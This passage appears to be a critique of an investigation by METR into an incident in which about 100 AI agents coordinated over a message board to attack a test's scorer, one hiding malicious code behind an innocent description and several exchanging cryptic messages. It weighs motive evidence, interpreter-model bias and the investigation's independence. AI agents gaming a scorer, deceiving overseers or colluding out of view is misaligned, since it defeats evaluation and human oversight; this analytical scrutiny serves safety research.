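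The table also has no comparison group, because all 100 agents in it had joined the attack. If agents that stayed out were just as interested in the scorer, this interest can't explain who joined. The investigators could have tagged the reasons of some of the roughly 500 other agents on the board, but the published analysis doesn't include this. A controlled test would be to truthfully tell a new set of agents that only the flag counts. Most should then submit the flag and stop if fear of the scorer was driving them, but many should carry on if they mainly wanted to explore or to help their peers.

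Nobody outside OpenAI could run this test on the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The terms of the investigation also excluded the questions of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. An observer would have to answer the first two questions to attribute a motive to the model across contexts. METR sometimes mentions a general inclination to help peers, but its evidence comes from one test over a few days. One OpenAI researcher told the team that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain the inclination without any loyalty to a group, but the investigation didn't cover this either.

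GPT-5.6 Sol, which interpreted the transcripts, may have supplied part of the pattern. It was the model behind about 5% of the agents, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had hidden malicious code behind an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make the deception clear. METR also noticed that agents understood one another's cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models. A related model might therefore be good at reading such messages, but people would have trouble noticing its errors. Investigators could give the same transcripts to a model from another developer, or to people who don't know how the incident ended, and see whether they infer the same motives.

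OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, supplied the records, and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions. Six closely resemble questions METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. In the forum discussion, critics objected to these limits and argued that the investigation wasn't truly independent. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI also invited METR's team back twice and gave it more records.

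OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they contained only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. The later set included nearly every agent that had used the message board, and METR estimates that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. The team could match most messages to their writers and readers, and work out how the projects had developed, only after it had this later set. One commenter expects this to become a general problem, because coordination between agents may not be obvious from any single transcript. An investigator who has only a few transcripts will tend to find individual agents' motives, whether or not the group had an aim of its own.
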